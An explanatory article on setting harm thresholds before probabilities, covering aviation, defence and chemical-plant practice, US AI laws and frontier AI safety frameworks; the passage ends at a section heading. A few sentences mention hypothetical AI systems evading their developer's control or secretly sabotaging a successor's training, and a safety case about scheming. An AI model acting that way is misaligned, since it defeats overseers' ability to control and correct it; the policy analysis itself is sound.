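# Setting harm thresholds independently of their probability in risk assessment

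## What it means to set a harm threshold before estimating its probability

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a machine, a building or a technology, how bad the result would be and how probable it is. Assessors usually combine severity and probability into one measure and then judge whether it is acceptable. Engineers who certify airliners, write software for weapons, design dams and reactors or choose sites for chemical plants often start by setting a harm threshold, which is how bad an outcome must be to count as unacceptable, before anyone estimates how likely that outcome is. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, have adopted versions of this practice.

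### Severity, likelihood and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, severity, likelihood and risk. In *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for safety work on military equipment, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. Severity is the amount of harm the accident could do, in deaths, injuries, damage or financial loss. Likelihood, called probability in the standard, is the chance that the accident happens. Risk is the combination of severity and likelihood.

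A likelihood means little without a stated period or number of uses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an aircraft crashing in a given year is already bad, but the same chance on each flight gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash over a thousand flights.

The simplest way to combine harm and probability is to multiply them. An accident that would kill 100 people and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that would kill one person and has a 1-in-100 chance. But only the first accident exceeds a harm threshold of 50 deaths, and it would still exceed it if its yearly chance were one in ten billion. A risk threshold limits harm and probability together. It might require that the yearly chance of 50 or more deaths be at most one in a million, or P(deaths ≥ 50) ≤ 10⁻⁶, where 50 deaths is the harm threshold.

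### Harm, risk, capability and compute thresholds

OpenAI's safety policy sets a harm threshold by defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a critical scoring of such policies, objects that this definition serves to classify dangerous capabilities and is not a risk tolerance, which would also need a probability.

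British nuclear regulation uses risk thresholds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI model's developer has to add safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets it at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the large developers' industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible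 pathogen.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The paper proposes using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds.

Harm and risk thresholds concern what happens to people, while capability and compute thresholds measure the model as a proxy for that harm. Compute is the rougher proxy of the two because better algorithms keep letting smaller models do more, and the Frontier Model Forum regards it as at best a first filter. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability measures take impact into account while avoiding the compounding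 uncertainties of likelihood estimates. They also concede that such measures contain an unstated tolerance for risk. This is because choosing a capability threshold requires some guess about how capability leads to deaths.

### Three practices and one storage tank

Setting severity first can lead to three kinds of rule. A permitted-probability rule uses severity to decide how improbable the outcome must be made. A required-safeguards rule uses severity alone to decide which protections apply, without explicitly considering likelihood. A worst-case rule specifies one bad event that the plant or its neighbours must survive, however unlikely it is, and replaces likelihood with a judgment about which events are credible.

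Suppose a company wants to put a tank holding 60 tonnes of liquefied ammonia on a hillside above a village of 300 people. After a public meeting, the regulator decides that any accident that could kill more than ten villagers is unacceptable. Engineers then calculate that if all the ammonia escaped on a still night, it could form a cold, dense cloud that would flow downhill and could kill eighty people. The tank exceeds the regulator's threshold, although nobody has yet estimated the probability of such an accident.

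**Under a permitted-probability rule**, the regulator has a schedule that sets a maximum frequency for each level of severity. For accidents above the harm threshold, the maximum is one in a million per year, so the engineers now need to estimate a likelihood. Records from similar tanks suggest one large rupture per 100,000 tank-years, which is ten times too often. The company offers to build a containment wall. The wall's chance of failing when needed can be at most the permitted frequency divided by the rupture frequency, or 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁵, which is one in ten. A wall that fails one time in twenty reduces the frequency to one in two million per year, and the tank passes. This calculation is valid only if the wall and tank fail independently, so it would not hold if an earthquake could crack both.

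The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large airliners, sets levels of harm before manufacturers estimate how likely they are. The worse a failure's effects on the aircraft and the people in it, the lower the probability the manufacturer has to demonstrate, down to about one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would kill several people.

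**Under a required-safeguards rule**, any tank that could kill more than ten people needs a double wall, a shut-off valve that staff can close from a distance, gas detectors wired to a siren in the village and a yearly inspection by an outside firm. Once the company has put all of these in place and an inspector has checked them, it has met the rule. The requirements are the same for a rusting tank beside a busy road and a new one behind a fence. The people who wrote the rule presumably thought about likelihood when they chose measures to prevent accidents, but no one had to write down a probability or defend it.

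The same airliner guidance contains a rule of this type. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the severity of a malfunction determines how rigorous the development process must be. Most frontier AI policies work similarly. Crossing a capability threshold triggers closer inspection or heavier safeguards, usually with no stated probability of harm.

Under a worst-case rule, a panel of experts has to choose which accident to assess. For a modern steel ammonia tank, one member proposes that the vessel splits open and releases everything at once. The others do not consider this credible, so the panel settles on a smaller accident in which the largest pipe shears off and ammonia pours out for ten minutes. The engineers calculate that the cloud would stay lethal for 600 metres, and about forty people live within that distance. The company must therefore move the tank, store less in it or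 add a barrier that the panel trusts to hold. Showing that such pipes break once in ten million years would not change this requirement. The panel either counts a barrier or leaves it out, so the company gets no partial credit for a wall that works nineteen times in twenty.

Land-use planning around chemical plants works roughly like this in parts of Europe, and designers of dams and reactors choose the floods, earthquakes and pipe breaks they plan for in a similar way. *Land Use Planning Guidelines* (Christou, Struckl and Biermann, 2006), written for the EU's law on major chemical accidents, describes a "consequence-based" method that uses one or more worst credible scenarios. Experts choose the scenarios from judgment, past accidents and qualitative studies of the hazards. The reasoning is that protection good enough for the worst accident is good enough for every smaller one. But planners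 may drop extremely unlikely scenarios as not credible, and Christou and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood implicitly enters the method at this step. In the invented case, the number of possible deaths fell from eighty to forty when the panel ruled out a steel tank splitting.

Christou and colleagues also describe a cruder, related method, in which planners look up a fixed safety distance by type of industry or by the substance and quantity stored. The table doesn't explicitly account for the plant's design or safety measures, which makes it similar to a required-safeguards rule. Their "risk-based" alternative estimates both consequences and frequencies. In Ireland, the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), a consultation draft, uses this alternative and gives planners frequencies for the accident scenarios.

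### Why fix severity first

Often nobody knows the probability. Christou and colleagues present the consequence-based method as a way to avoid quantifying accident frequencies, which are uncertain. Even the Federal Aviation Administration, which has decades of flight data, exempts certain failures of evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from its probability limits, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the odds. It accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

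The gap is wider for AI, where the Frontier Model Forum points to a lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures. AIGI (2025), the AI governance initiative at Oxford's Martin School, wants numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, but accepts that assessors should use scenarios instead when the error bars are unacceptably large, as they are for some risks. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that teaches novices about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which might be tolerable if those novices had almost no chance of getting the materials. Without a reliable estimate of that chance, they set their recommended threshold cautiously, at the point where the model is substantially more useful for such an attack than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals.

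Not knowing how likely a harm is gives a good reason to require safeguards or design for the worst case, but a weak reason to set a permitted probability, because applying that rule still requires an estimate later. The tank's engineers still needed a rupture rate, and an error in it would have led them to design the wrong wall.

Another reason to set the threshold first is that an owner who has already built and paid for the tank can respond to a failed test by arguing that twelve deaths are not so different from ten, instead of fixing the tank. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies, which have less room for motivated reasoning when a limit is set in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) likewise insists that testers agree on capability thresholds while they design a test, rather than debate them once results come in. Safeguards against biological or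 cyber attacks can also take a lot of time and money to prepare, so a developer who waits for a finished model before deciding what counts as dangerous may have none ready.

These points support setting a threshold early, but they apply equally to risk thresholds and harm thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe established risk management as a process in which organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk, including likelihood, at the planning stage, before they analyse anything. Severity, however, is often harder to fudge than likelihood. An engineer under pressure can halve a tank's estimated rupture rate by choosing a different set of records, but anyone can count the houses below it.

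The remaining reason to set the threshold first is that people without technical training can help decide it. How many deaths make an accident unacceptable is a question of values, and villagers can argue about it at a public meeting without a probability model. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on this kind of judgment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats these bans as claims that some risks are categorically intolerable, and discusses AI thresholds alongside them. Raman and colleagues want government regulators to set the acceptable levels of severity, partly because damage that a rich country could afford to repair may be a catastrophe in a poor one.

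Leaving the public to decide what counts as severe harm can also leave the term undefined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for arguing that a model could not cause severe harm without formally defining severe harm, whereas a medical safety case would name specific patient outcomes. DeepMind states that the exact threshold is "the purview of society". That is a reasonable view about who should decide, but it doesn't give engineers a threshold to test against.

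People who agree on what counts as a catastrophe can still disagree about how likely one is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which MIT FutureTech, a research group, fixed five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and then asked experts to spread 100 points across them for each of 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030. The paper gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. The experts put at least a 10 per cent chance on catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are.

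One objection is that a severity threshold doesn't help people decide which dangers to address first. Two tanks that could each kill eighty people fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one is a thousand times more likely to burst.

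## Choosing the harm and drawing the line

A single threshold can't rank two tanks that both exceed it, so some fields use several. The Department of Defense standard on system safety, MIL-STD-882E, sorts possible accidents into four severity categories. An accident belongs in the highest category for which it meets at least one criterion.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
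| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day's work | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
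| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The top category starts at one death and has no upper limit, so it covers both the electrocution of one technician and the loss of a ship with everyone aboard. That suits a standard that then ranks hazards by probability and sets how thoroughly software must be checked. Anyone who wants to separate disasters from smaller accidents needs a higher threshold, and has to choose which harms count, how large they must be, whether to add up separate events and whether it matters if the damage is permanent.

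### Deaths, injuries and dollars

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The harm must also come from one of three kinds of conduct, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a model made a mistake in a bridge's design and the collapse killed two hundred people, the accident would probably fall outside the definition. So would a drop in a company's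 share price, because the bill does not count lost equity as property damage.

Raman and colleagues point out that a society might tolerate quite different risks if it measured harm by quality of life instead of lives lost. For example, a three-week blackout might kill few people but make a whole city miserable.

A definition that sets one threshold in deaths and another in dollars also implies an exchange rate between them. California's $1 billion divided by 50 people gives $20 million per person. This can be compared with the value of a statistical life, which government economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's value for 2023 was about $13 million. At that value,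 50 deaths come to $650 million, so California's dollar threshold is about one and a half times as high as its death threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm with much higher and vaguer figures. If its "thousands" of casualties and "hundreds of billions" of dollars are read as low as possible, as 1,000 people and $100 billion, the ratio is $100 million a person. That is five times California's ratio and more than seven times the Department of Transportation's value.

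It would be wrong to treat these ratios as considered judgments about what a life is worth.

 

Legislators seem not to have calculated these ratios. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 2025 draft gives a threshold of more than 100 people alongside the same $1 billion, or $10 million a person. Halving the number of people without changing the dollar figure doubled the ratio, and probably nobody meant to double the dollar value of a life. The US military also has two ratios. MIL-STD-882E puts a death in the same category as a $10 million loss, while the Naval Safety Command, which classifies accidents after they happen, uses $2.5 million.

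Thresholds set in dollars also go out of date. The Department of Defense raised its dollar figures in the 2012 revision of the standard. At 3 per cent inflation, California's $1 billion threshold would lose half its value in about 23 years, so the law would gradually cover smaller disasters.

The exchange rate matters most when an incident does both kinds of damage. Suppose a cyberattack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. It crosses neither of California's thresholds, even though the property loss is equivalent to another 45 deaths at the law's own ratio. A drafter could avoid this by adding the two fractions, deaths/50 + damage/$1 billion, and setting the threshold at 1, which this attack would exceed with a score of 1.7.

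### Fifty deaths or thousands

New York followed California's change. The state's RAISE Act first covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's figures and also requires the harm to come from a single incident. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

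OpenAI uses two harm thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore count under this framework but fall short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety work also covers many lesser harms. The legal framework's wording is slightly narrower than the law's because it mentions fatalities but not serious injuries, although it presents the figure as an example of what it covers and not as a limit.

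Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not define "catastrophic risk" with a number. It uses the term in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. Its one point of comparison is COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences at least as bad as those of the pandemic. With this wording, the company does not have to defend an arbitrary figure, but outsiders have little to check a borderline case against.

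| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
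| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure | No figure | None |

How much difference does it make whether the line is at 50 deaths or 1,000? That depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger, which engineers show with an exceedance curve. The curve gives the chance that harm in a given period is at least as large as a stated size. Take an invented technology for which, at ten deaths or more,

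P(at least n deaths in a year) = 0.02 × 10/n.

The yearly chance of an event that kills at least 10 people is 2 per cent. For at least 50 deaths it is 0.4 per cent, or about once in 250 years, and for at least 1,000 it is 0.02 per cent, or about once in 5,000 years. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 1,000 therefore makes qualifying events 20 times rarer. On the same curve, lowering it from 100 people to 50, as California did, makes them twice as frequent.

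A line at 1,000 deaths leaves out all of the smaller disasters. On this curve, years with between 50 and 1,000 deaths contribute about 0.6 expected deaths a year, as much as years with between 1,000 and 20,000.

A steeper curve would make the choice matter even more. If the chance fell with the square of the number of deaths, raising the threshold from 50 to 1,000 would cut the number of events caught by a factor of 400. Nobody has a reliable curve for AI, so people choosing between these thresholds can say which disasters they are leaving out but not how many.

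### Adding harms together and undoing them

The July draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law covers only a single incident. Suppose a model working without supervision defrauds 10,000 small firms of $150,000 each over a year. The $1.5 billion total would have exceeded the July draft's threshold as one scheme. Under the final wording, a court might well see 10,000 incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold.

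One practical argument for the narrower wording is that an explosion or a poisoning has a place, a date and a list of victims, whereas a total that builds up over years depends on when someone starts counting and which losses they blame on the model. But the narrower wording excludes much of what worries Raman and colleagues, who want thresholds to cover small harms that compound as well as single catastrophes. Their examples include large-scale discrimination by algorithms and economic losses from automation, where no single decision would come close to a catastrophe.

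Whether a harm is reversible can matter as much as its size. MIL-STD-882E classifies significant environmental damage as catastrophic if it is irreversible, but only as critical if it is reversible. SB 53 does not make this distinction, so losing a warehouse district that can be rebuilt counts the same as losing an equally valuable collection of paintings that nobody can replace.

OpenAI uses reversibility to decide which dangers to track most closely. Among other conditions, the severe harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. This excludes slow harms that society could still repair, again including many of the gradual harms on Raman and colleagues' list.

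Anthropic applies the idea to sabotage by AI systems. One of its thresholds concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", so the harm is itself a change in likelihood. A model that secretly corrupted its successor's training might hurt nobody at the time, and an assessor could judge the severity only by estimating how much more likely the sabotage had made a later disaster.

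### Likelihood in the wording

Even a threshold defined only by a number of deaths needs a verb, such as "could kill" or "is expected to kill", and the verb usually implies some likelihood. The ammonia tank from the previous section shows how much the choice of verb can matter. Suppose the regulator had set the threshold at fifty deaths. A complete rupture, which happens about once in 100,000 years, would kill eighty people. A sheared pipe would kill forty. The accident that the operators expect in the tank's lifetime is a leaking valve that puts three people in hospital.

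The tank is above the threshold if the rule covers any tank that *could* kill more than fifty people, because a rupture is possible. It is below the threshold if the rule uses the *worst credible* outcome, because the panel ruled out a rupture and assessed the pipe instead. It is far below it if the deaths must be a *probable consequence* of running the tank.

Both laws use a fourth wording, "foreseeable and material risk". The engineers foresaw the rupture, since they calculated its effects, so the answer depends on whether a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance is material. The definition sets no number for this. It is still a looser test than New York's earlier one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the RAISE bill once required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. On the invented exceedance curve, a disaster with at least 50 deaths has a 0.4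 per cent chance in a year, which many people would call material but few would call probable.

OpenAI's test is whether a severe harm is "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway to it. This keeps numbers out of the decision, but the result depends on the judgment of the analyst, who could find a pathway to almost any harm or dismiss most pathways as far-fetched.

Two careful assessors can therefore put the same hazard in different categories. Suppose the battery in a bomb-disposal robot sometimes catches fire while charging. One assessor pictures a technician who grabs the robot and permanently loses the use of two fingers, which makes the hazard critical under MIL-STD-882E. The other remembers that soldiers sleep above the charging room and calls the hazard catastrophic because a fire could kill them. Both have read the table correctly, but it classifies hazards by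 what an accident could result in, and they have imagined different accidents.

Assessors can also disagree about how far to follow the consequences. After a cyberattack on a hospital, one might count only the ruined computers, while another might also count the patients who died in ambulances on the way to a different hospital. A third source of disagreement is whether to take safeguards into account. Raman and colleagues recommend that some thresholds ignore a model's guardrails, because users can often get around them or remove them by training the model further.

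Guidance is meant to narrow these differences. Slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, on the 2012 standard show that a military programme needs formal approval before it uses its own severity definitions and must record the risks it has assessed. A reviewer can then at least see that one assessor was considering the soldiers upstairs.

Raman and colleagues recommend graded scales, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100. Assessors who expect 45 and 70 deaths from the same attack would agree on the band, even though their estimates fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. But bands only move the problem, since estimates of 95 and 105 would still fall into different ones. Raman and colleagues also propose a useful test of any threshold, which is whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. "Foreseeable and material"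 would probably fail this test in close cases.

### Who decides

California's legislature chose the harm but let companies decide how to test for it. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but according to the committee's September analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. To reduce opposition, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

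Many experts want more outside control than this. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average, −1.43. Having companies set them for now and governments later averaged −1.03, and having governments alone set them averaged −0.42. The experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, which averaged 1.08.

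Respondents worried most about conflicts of interest (1.54), and they agreed nearly as strongly that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56). Support was weaker for expressing thresholds in numbers (0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed. But verification is harder without numbers, because an auditor can check a claim about fifty deaths more easily than one about the destabilisation of global systems.

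The average response to the question about setting separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, was 1.22. This supports the laws' use of two units in their definitions, although the question was about risk thresholds, which include probability.

The experts favored input from the general public (0.66) less than input from academic and research institutions (1.43), and some doubted that the public knows enough about the technology. That concern is fair for capability or computing thresholds, which the survey also covered, but much weaker for harm thresholds, which are a question of values.

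The survey is limited as evidence for thresholds in general. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. About 70 per cent of the people they invited belonged to the OECD's expert network, and many participants skipped some questions.

Raman and colleagues propose that regulators set acceptable levels of severity, researchers and civil society evaluate how severe society-wide harms are, and developers show that their models stay below the limits. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that can change as assessments improve.

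They also hold that intolerable risks are absolute, so no benefit can justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Regulators would weigh benefits against risks only below that level. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires regular reports on whether the benefits of training and releasing its models justify the risks, with no exception for catastrophic risks. If Raman and colleagues are right, this weighing has to stop at a harm threshold, so a company that continues it beyond that point has not really set a threshold.

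## Letting severity set the permitted probability and the required rigour

Once a regulator has decided which harms are unacceptable, manufacturers need to know what to do about parts that could cause them. Aviation rules set a maximum probability of failure for such a part when engineers can estimate how often it fails, and require safeguards when they can't.

### From an effect to a number

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the method in its circular AC 25.1309-1B. A manufacturer begins by listing failure conditions, which are the effects that failures or errors could have on the aircraft and the people in or near it. Engineers work out what would happen if each function, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway, stopped, went wrong or started by itself. They do this for the whole aircraft and for each system, and they also examine equipment that is dangerous in itself,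 such as pressure bottles. Then they consider combinations of failures, because several minor ones can together cause a catastrophe.

The engineers next put each failure condition into one of five classes, using judgment, tests and simulators but not failure rates. They have to consider anything that would worsen the effect, such as bad weather, or reduce it, such as a crew that notices and corrects the problem. The class then determines the highest permitted probability.

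| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few other people | 10⁻⁷ |
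| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

"Multiple" means two or more, so one passenger's death makes a failure condition hazardous, and a second makes it catastrophic and cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100. The scale makes no further distinctions above two deaths.

The probabilities are averages over all the hours that aircraft of the type will fly. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in total. Over that time, a major failure condition exactly at its limit would occur about 600 times, a hazardous one six times and a catastrophic one 0.06 times. The catastrophic figure fits the FAA's term for that limit, "extremely improbable", which it defines as not expected to happen in the life of the whole fleet.

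The manufacturer must show that the design meets the limit, and the severity class also determines how much analysis this takes. For a minor condition, engineers review the design and installation. For a major one, a good service record on similar aircraft can be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually need a detailed quantitative analysis. Engineers might work out what each component's failure would do, or start from the catastrophe and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it.

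Component data are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures. But a low calculated probability doesn't make a design acceptable if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the circular's appendix, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that system faults should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking every hazard against this shared total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

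10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The tenth was a rough estimate and the hundred was an assumption. If a modern airliner had 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, together they would cause a catastrophe every two million hours, five times as often as the regulators intended. Many conditions are presumably much less likely than their limits allow.

The regulators had to start from an overall accident rate because they could not have derived 10⁻⁹ from a harm threshold alone. Anyone applying the method in another field needs an equivalent rate and has to decide how many possible causes of catastrophe to divide it among.

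The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It denies that the numbers are targets for the accident rate. The safety record is a fair defence of the method as a whole, but weaker support for 10⁻⁹ in particular, because the same aircraft also had to satisfy a rule that applies regardless of probability.

### Why one failure must never be enough

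That rule requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. Even a valve that would fail once in a trillion hours can't be the only thing keeping the aircraft flying. Reactor designers apply similar reasoning to much larger events.

The exceptions are narrow. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would be certain that it could not happen, but they may not base this argument on a probability. They also don't have to combine a single failure with weather or operating conditions that are themselves extremely remote. A few hazards have their own rules. For example, the brake rule allows a single failure to increase the aircraft's stopping distance to at most double.

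Designers usually satisfy the rule with a backup. Suppose that two independent channels can each move an aircraft's elevators, which control its pitch, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the limit. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. That only just passes.

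Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as a leak that drips fluid onto both connectors. The chance of losing both becomes

10⁻¹⁰ + (0.01 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is a hundred times the limit. Adding a third channel in reach of the same leak would leave the figure at 10⁻⁷. To meet the limit, shared causes would have to account for fewer than about one failure in 10,000. Demonstrating this from records, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30,000 channel failures without a single shared one.

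The FAA avoids this problem by counting any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The leak would therefore break the rule however unlikely it was, and the engineers would have to separate the connectors. They look for shared causes like this by checking what sits close together in each part of the aircraft, studying outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and asking whether one mistake in design or maintenance could affect both channels.

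A backup that fails silently causes a similar problem. If mechanics check the second channel only every 1,000 flight hours, it will be broken about 0.5 per cent of the time on average. The chance of losing both is then 10⁻⁵ × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times the limit. By the circular's arithmetic, the chance that the backup has already failed must be no more than 10⁻⁴, so someone or something has to check it about every ten hours.

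The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation that the circular accompanies, tightened the requirements for such pairs. If one silent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer must first show that a more fault-tolerant design is impractical.

### Why software needs a different rule

All of this arithmetic depends on failure rates. Engineers can estimate them for hardware because parts wear out or break at random and operators keep records. Software instead fails in situations that its designers got wrong, and every copy fails in the same way, so two channels running the same program are not independent. The Department of Defense accepts in MIL-STD-882E that past records can't supply a failure probability for a piece of software, and that the probability is hard to estimate in any other way.

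Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a manufacturer could not test a program for long enough to show that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives T hours of realistic testing without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, testers need this chance to be at most 0.05 when λ is 10⁻⁹. That takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years, and testing would have to start again whenever someone fixed a bug.

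Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for T hours without failing, they should put the chance that it survives another t hours at T/(T + t). After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10,000 is only 50%. To justify 10⁻⁹ after a realistic amount of testing, an engineer would need to be very confident before the tests began, based on other evidence.

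Separate teams could write different programs for the two channels, in the hope that two modest failure rates would multiply to give a very low one. This works only if the programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, all written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

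A well-made program may contain no dangerous errors, but testing can't establish that to the standard the FAA applies to hardware. So the FAA instead accepts evidence about how the manufacturer developed the software.

The accepted guidance is DO-178C (2011), from the US standards body RTCA. Its five levels match the FAA's five classes. Each level has objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and a standard for how thoroughly tests must exercise the code.

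| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program pushes an aircraft's nose down if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and a sensor reports that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. Level C needs only one test with all three conditions true, so that the instruction runs. Level B also needs a test in which the program does nothing. Level A needs four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each have a different condition false. However, none of these tests would reveal that the program should not have relied on the sensor.

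The main objection to this approach is that nobody has shown how much safety the extra rigour adds. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not imply any particular failure rate. Levels A and B differ by two objectives, a stricter coverage standard and more checking by people who did not write the code. The permitted probabilities for the corresponding classes differ by a factor of 100, and there is no good evidence that the additional work makes software 100 times more reliable. The good record of airliner software reflects the whole system of design, backups and regulation, so it can't show how much level A adds to level B.

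Rigour is still useful, because reading the code and tracing its requirements do find errors, and it makes sense to look harder where an error could kill people. But the evidence doesn't support treating level A as equivalent to 10⁻⁹ in a safety case.

### Severity and control in defence software

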